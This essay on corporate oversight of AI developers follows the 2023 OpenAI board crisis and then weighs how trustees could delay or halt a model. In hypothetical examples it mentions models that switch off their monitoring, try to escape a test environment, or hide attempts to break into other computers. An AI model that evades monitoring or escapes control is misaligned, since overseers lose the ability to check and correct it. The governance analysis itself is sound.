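A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023. Three directors had left earlier that year and the others had not replaced them, so six remained. Two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Outvoting Altman and Brockman required all four of their votes.

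Their main complaint was that Altman kept things from them. Toner testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, recalled that the whole board was extremely concerned that it had not been told beforehand (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The directors also believed that Altman had lied or withheld information about OpenAI's safety processes and his ownership of its startup fund (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

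At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussion down. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever later testified that he had believed Murati's accounts without checking them with the other people involved.

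### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They had not warned Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years and supplied its computing power.

On Friday they told Altman and published the news. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors had removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned that day, and three more people then left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

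On Saturday investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which made it even less clear to them what Altman had done. The directors began to discuss bringing him back. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, but the companies did not merge.

On Sunday the talks with Altman failed. The directors said that dismissing him was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission, because his lack of openness had made it impossible to supervise the company, but again they gave no examples. By then Murati wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Overnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

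On Monday the staff sent the directors a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, four days after signing Altman's dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft had proposed 14 people for the new board, but only one ever joined, some months later, according to Lopatto.

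Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He left the company in May 2024.

### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

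WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers and described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It said they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

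The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had never learned what happened. But Toner's account is consistent with the main finding, since she too described a pattern of dishonesty rather than a single dangerous product.

The episode therefore cannot show how staff would react if directors halted a model after a frightening test. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety tests.

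### Why the directors lost

Many people blame poor preparation, and plenty of evidence supports them. The directors appointed Murati without making sure she would defend their decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her concerns had influenced the directors. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had held back to see how the wind would turn, without grasping that "she was the wind". Murati says she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. On either account, the directors should have found out before Friday whether she would support them.

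Nadella told the court that he could not get clear answers from the directors either. He called the dismissal "amateur city", as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. The directors had a reason for secrecy before the decision, because anyone they consulted might have warned Altman, but that did not prevent them from giving examples afterwards.

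Another explanation is that the staff did not accept the directors' right to make such a decision. Toner and McCauley worked elsewhere and did not always attend board meetings in person. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's legal purpose, but it must have sounded like a threat to employees who had spent years building the company. A better press release would not have solved this problem, because the directors needed to explain to staff, long before any crisis, when they might act against the company's interests and why.

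The bleakest explanation is that the directors could never have won, because they controlled the legal entity but not what made it valuable. Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft was also offering the staff jobs, so they could threaten to leave without risking their careers. Most of them stood to gain from the share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

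Preparation would probably have helped, but how much is uncertain. If Murati had appeared with the directors on Friday and presented three documented examples, some employees might have waited to hear more, and the letter might have attracted 400 signatures instead of 750. That could have given the directors several more weeks and a better settlement. It is less likely that they could have kept Altman out for a year if Microsoft had wanted him back.

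A halt requires less sacrifice from everyone than dismissing the chief executive. Staff keep their leader and their jobs, and trustees can lift the halt when the company fixes the problem. But the chief executive stays in office and can use the company's whole communications department to argue against the trustees.

### Time, staff and money

Trustees with other full-time jobs need their employers' written agreement to release them at short notice, perhaps for up to a month. Without this, a trustee might have to choose between the trust's most important work and a board meeting at the charity they run. The company should pay trustees for the extra days at a rate fixed in advance, so that a long dispute does not cost them money.

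The trust's staff would probably include a few engineers, a lawyer and someone to deal with the press. The trust should employ them directly, because an engineer on loan from the company has to go back to it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a team, but its size and employer are not public.

Helen Toner's experience shows why trustees need their own lawyers. In December 2023 she told the *Wall Street Journal* that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned the directors that they could be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. She thought the lawyer was trying to intimidate them into resigning. A company's lawyers act for the company, so a trustee who hears such a warning needs a separate lawyer who can say at short notice whether it is true.

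US law already provides a model for the trustees' budget, which a trust agreement could copy almost word for word. Since 2002 it has required listed companies to let their audit committees, which oversee the accounts, hire their own lawyers and advisers. The company must pay for them, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate.

Management could still pay late during a dispute, so an endowment would be safer. A staff of 12 might cost $6 million a year, and outside lawyers and tests another $2 million. A fund of about $267 million earning 3% after inflation could cover this indefinitely. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford that, but management would be wary of giving potential opponents so much money. A cheaper version would be a $20 million reserve that the trustees could spend only during a halt.

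### Lawsuits and silence

A trustee who halts a profitable model may face an expensive lawsuit even if they have a strong defence. Delaware law allows a trust agreement to protect trustees from liability for anything except their own wilful misconduct. Such a clause would stop most claims from succeeding, but someone would still have to pay the trustee's legal fees until a judge dismissed the case.

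Trustees need a right to have the company pay their legal bills as they arise, and insurance that pays the trustees directly if the company refuses. The trust should hold the policy, because the company's managers could otherwise let it lapse or replace it with a cheaper one that excludes disputes between the company and its trustees. The cover should last for several years after a trustee leaves, because people often sue long after the event.

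The directors that trustees elect need the same protection. Delaware law protects a director of a public benefit corporation who has no personal stake in a decision and is properly informed, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. This standard gives strong protection to a director who halts a model on the basis of a written evaluation, but less to one who acts on a rumour or second-hand screenshots.

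Trustees also need written permission to explain their decisions publicly. A standard confidentiality agreement would prevent them from responding when the company gives its own account. The agreement could instead allow them to say that they had halted a model, describe the danger in general terms and correct false claims about their reasons. They would still be forbidden to disclose anything that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The company should not be able to pay departing trustees to stay silent.

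### Advice on Claude Mythos Preview

Trustees can avoid most of these troubles if managers take their advice. The *Financial Times* reported that trustees of the LTBT had encouraged Anthropic to limit its release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated April 7, described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix such flaws before attackers found them.

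If the newspaper is right, this is the best public evidence that the trust has influenced a decision about a model. According to the members' listed dates, the trust had only three trustees at that time, including Fontaine, who had the national security background to judge what hackers might do with such a model. Anthropic also says that one of the trust's tasks is to advise the board and leadership on AI's risks, so the trustees were doing part of their job.

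How much credit the trustees deserve depends on what managers would have done without them. "Encouraged" could mean that the trustees talked reluctant managers out of a general launch, or that they approved of a plan the managers had already made. Anthropic later described the limited release as the company's own choice. Managers also had good reason to be careful, since a wave of break-ins traced to their model would have damaged the company.

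Advice can be a sign of strength if managers follow it because they know what the trustees could do if ignored. The trustees could not have blocked the release, but they could have started replacing directors. Managers may instead have listened simply because they respected the trustees, and that respect might not be enough in a disagreement with more money at stake.

Advice can also replace a formal power over time. The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the British monarch had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. The monarch can also legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Monarchs kept giving advice while the veto became unusable, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. If trustees only advise, their veto could also become unusable after ten years, even if the trust agreement stays the same.

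To prevent this, the trustees could keep a record of the advice they give and how managers respond. If managers accepted only the easy suggestions, the record would make that obvious. The trustees could also occasionally use their formal powers on small matters, so that people at the company get used to it.

### Smaller steps before a full halt

A trustee who can only allow a model or stop it completely will hesitate to act on moderate evidence. Graded steps let trustees match their response to the strength of the evidence.

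| Step | Example | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a deadline | Managers have 48 hours to explain why the model switched off its monitoring | Staff time |
| Short delay | The release moves back 14 days while evaluators repeat a test | Two weeks of sales |
| Partial halt | Only selected customers may use the model, or training may continue only up to a set amount of computing power | Some sales, or slower progress |
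| Full halt | All training and use of the model stop | Most or all of the income expected from the model |

Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can put a whole drug trial on hold, or only part of it, such as the group receiving the highest dose. It also tells the company what it must do before the trial can resume. Trustees should do this too, since a company that knows which test its model has to pass can work on passing it instead of fighting the trustees.

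Judging by Zico Kolter's testimony about delays and requests for data, OpenAI's safety committee has already used the milder steps. Nobody threatened to resign over them. If trustees are wrong, a small step such as a 14-day delay also does limited damage to the company and to their reputations.

But managers may treat each step as the start of a negotiation, and use the time to organise opposition to the next one. There may also be no time for questions if a model is trying to escape its test environment. The trustees must therefore be able to go straight to a full halt. They should order one as soon as they see the results they chose in advance as grounds for stopping. Otherwise they will be tempted to ask for one more test, because that is easier than stopping the company.

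A halt that expires after 30 days unless the trustees renew it would frighten staff and investors less than an open-ended one, and it would force the trustees to look at the evidence again. But a trustee who is ill or wavering on the thirtieth day could allow a dangerous model to go ahead. A safer rule would require the trustees to review the halt after 30 days but keep it in force until a majority voted to lift it.

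### Publishing reasons

One reason for trustees to publish their reasoning is to prepare staff for a major decision. If trustees have explained ten small decisions over three years, staff will know how they think when they make a big one. Outsiders can also judge whether the trustees apply the same standard each time. Anthropic's trustees could start with the trust's commentary in the company's annual public benefit report.

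Publishing details of a dangerous AI ability could help criminals. Trustees who write for publication may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, and executives may be less frank with them if they expect to read about the conversation later.

Delaying the full explanation can deal with much of this. The US Federal Reserve announces its interest-rate decisions at once, with a short explanation, and publishes fuller minutes three weeks later. Ben Bernanke, an LTBT trustee, began the Fed's regular press conferences in 2011, so at least one trustee knows how to explain an unpopular decision to markets. Trustees could announce a halt immediately with one concrete reason, then publish a longer account once the company has fixed the flaw. If they allow a model despite a serious warning, they should explain that too, because otherwise the public would hear only about the halts.

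### Rehearsing a halt

Bank regulators have learned to take over a company at short notice. In the United States they usually close a failing bank on a Friday and try to reopen its branches on Monday under a new owner found in advance. OpenAI's directors also acted on a Friday, but by Monday they had already named a second interim chief executive. In October 2014 American and British finance ministers, central bankers and regulators met in Washington to practise handling the collapse of a large international bank. They wanted to know who would call whom, and whether each side's plans depended on something the other would not do.

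Trustees could spend an afternoon twice a year rehearsing a veto. One person would play the chief executive, another the main supplier of computing power, and a third an employee organising a petition. The trustees would have to draft a statement, answer hostile questions and decide whether to give way. They would soon discover if nobody had the suppliers' phone numbers or if two trustees disagreed about what would justify a halt.

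The plan the trustees practise should cover the first week. Before the announcement, they would confirm that a majority of them would still support the halt if it became unpopular. They would also brief a few senior researchers whose support matters and find out whether they would speak in public. Within hours of the announcement, the trustees would meet the staff in person and present the evidence. They would then call the largest investors, the computing suppliers and the relevant regulators. At Anthropic, where trustees must act through directors, the plan would also need replacement directors and an interim chief executive who had agreed to serve.

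Executives could reasonably be alarmed that their trustees practise overruling them. A joint exercise with management would reduce the suspicion and test whether the company could stop a training run safely. The trustees would still need to practise some parts alone, because a manager who has seen the whole plan would know where to apply pressure.

### What the stock-market listing adds

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its share price has given the public a running estimate of what any safety decision costs. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall by 10% after a halt, the press will report that a few trustees have destroyed $100 billion in a day. There will be no comparable figure for the harm they may have prevented. Kahn expected the listing to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks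 the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so their experience offers little guidance.

How far the share price fell after a halt would depend partly on what investors had expected. *Time* reported in 2024 that, after the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's then general counsel told customers and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. This may have reassured them, but investors who believe that trustees will never disrupt the company will be more shocked when they do. Regular small interventions would also help, because the share price would already reflect the chance of a halt.

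Listing also makes it much easier to sue directors for getting the balance between profit and public benefit wrong. At an unlisted public benefit corporation in Delaware, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring such a case, which would mean $20 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion. At a listed company, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. An investor could use this rule to sue directors who halted a model, but a charity worried about AI could also buy $2 million of shares and sue directors who ignored the public benefit.

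Investors can also sue if a company misleads them. Suppose trustees secretly halt a model on Monday, executives assure investors on Wednesday that it will launch on time, and the news leaks on Friday. People who bought shares on Thursday would have a strong claim against the company. They might also sue the trustees, arguing that electing most of the board gives the trustees control of the company. Nasdaq's rules generally require companies to disclose important news promptly, so trustees cannot count on having weeks to discuss a halt privately. The trustees and the company should therefore agree beforehand on a draft announcement for each kind of halt.

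Staff wealth could be the hardest pressure to resist. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. Ordinary employees have much less, but an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if the price fell by 20%. That employee may sincerely believe the trustees have misread the evidence, and it would be hard for anyone, including the employee, to tell how much the money had influenced the belief.

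On the other hand, a listing lets staff sell shares and invest elsewhere once any initial ban on selling ends. An employee who has paid off a house and put the rest in an ordinary fund has less reason to fight a halt. A developer could encourage this by letting staff sell a fixed share of their stock every quarter under prearranged plans, which also avoids suspicions of insider trading.

### A halt while a rival continues

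Suppose a publicly traded developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model. Outside evaluators find that it sometimes hides its attempts to break into other computers, and the trustees think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. A three-month halt would cost $5 billion in sales. A rival plans to release a similar model in six weeks.

Managers will argue that the halt achieves nothing because the rival will cause the same harm anyway. Trustees can include the chance of this in their calculation. As before, suppose halting a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50. If the model is dangerous, let *r* be the chance that the rival's model will cause the same harm despite the halt. Halting is better when *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50(1 − *r*)).

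| Chance that the rival causes the same harm (*r*) | Halt if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 2% |
| 80% | About 9% |
| 90% | About 17% |
| 98% | 50% |

With a 10% chance of danger, the trustees should halt the model if *r* is 80%, but not if it is 90%. The argument about rivals is therefore serious, but it depends on *r*, which nobody can measure well. Managers will tend to put it close to 100%. The trustees should ask why, since the rival may have trained its model differently or found the same flaw and fixed it. The formula also leaves out the possibility that two dangerous models would do more harm than one.

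The trustees can also reduce *r* by giving the rival and the government the details of the flaw, since the rival may then test for it before launching. This is a strong reason to publish at least something quickly, because a secret halt protects nobody from the rival's model. A partial halt may be better still, in which the developer could give the model only to a few hundred organisations that defend computer networks. This would save some of the income and help the defenders prepare for the rival's launch.

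The worst week for the trustees would probably be the seventh, when the rival has launched, customers are leaving and no disaster has happened. If they had only promised to wait until they felt confident, they would find it very hard to keep waiting. They would be in a better position if they had announced on the first day which tests the model must pass. A week without an accident at another company is weak evidence about a different model, particularly if the danger might take months to appear.
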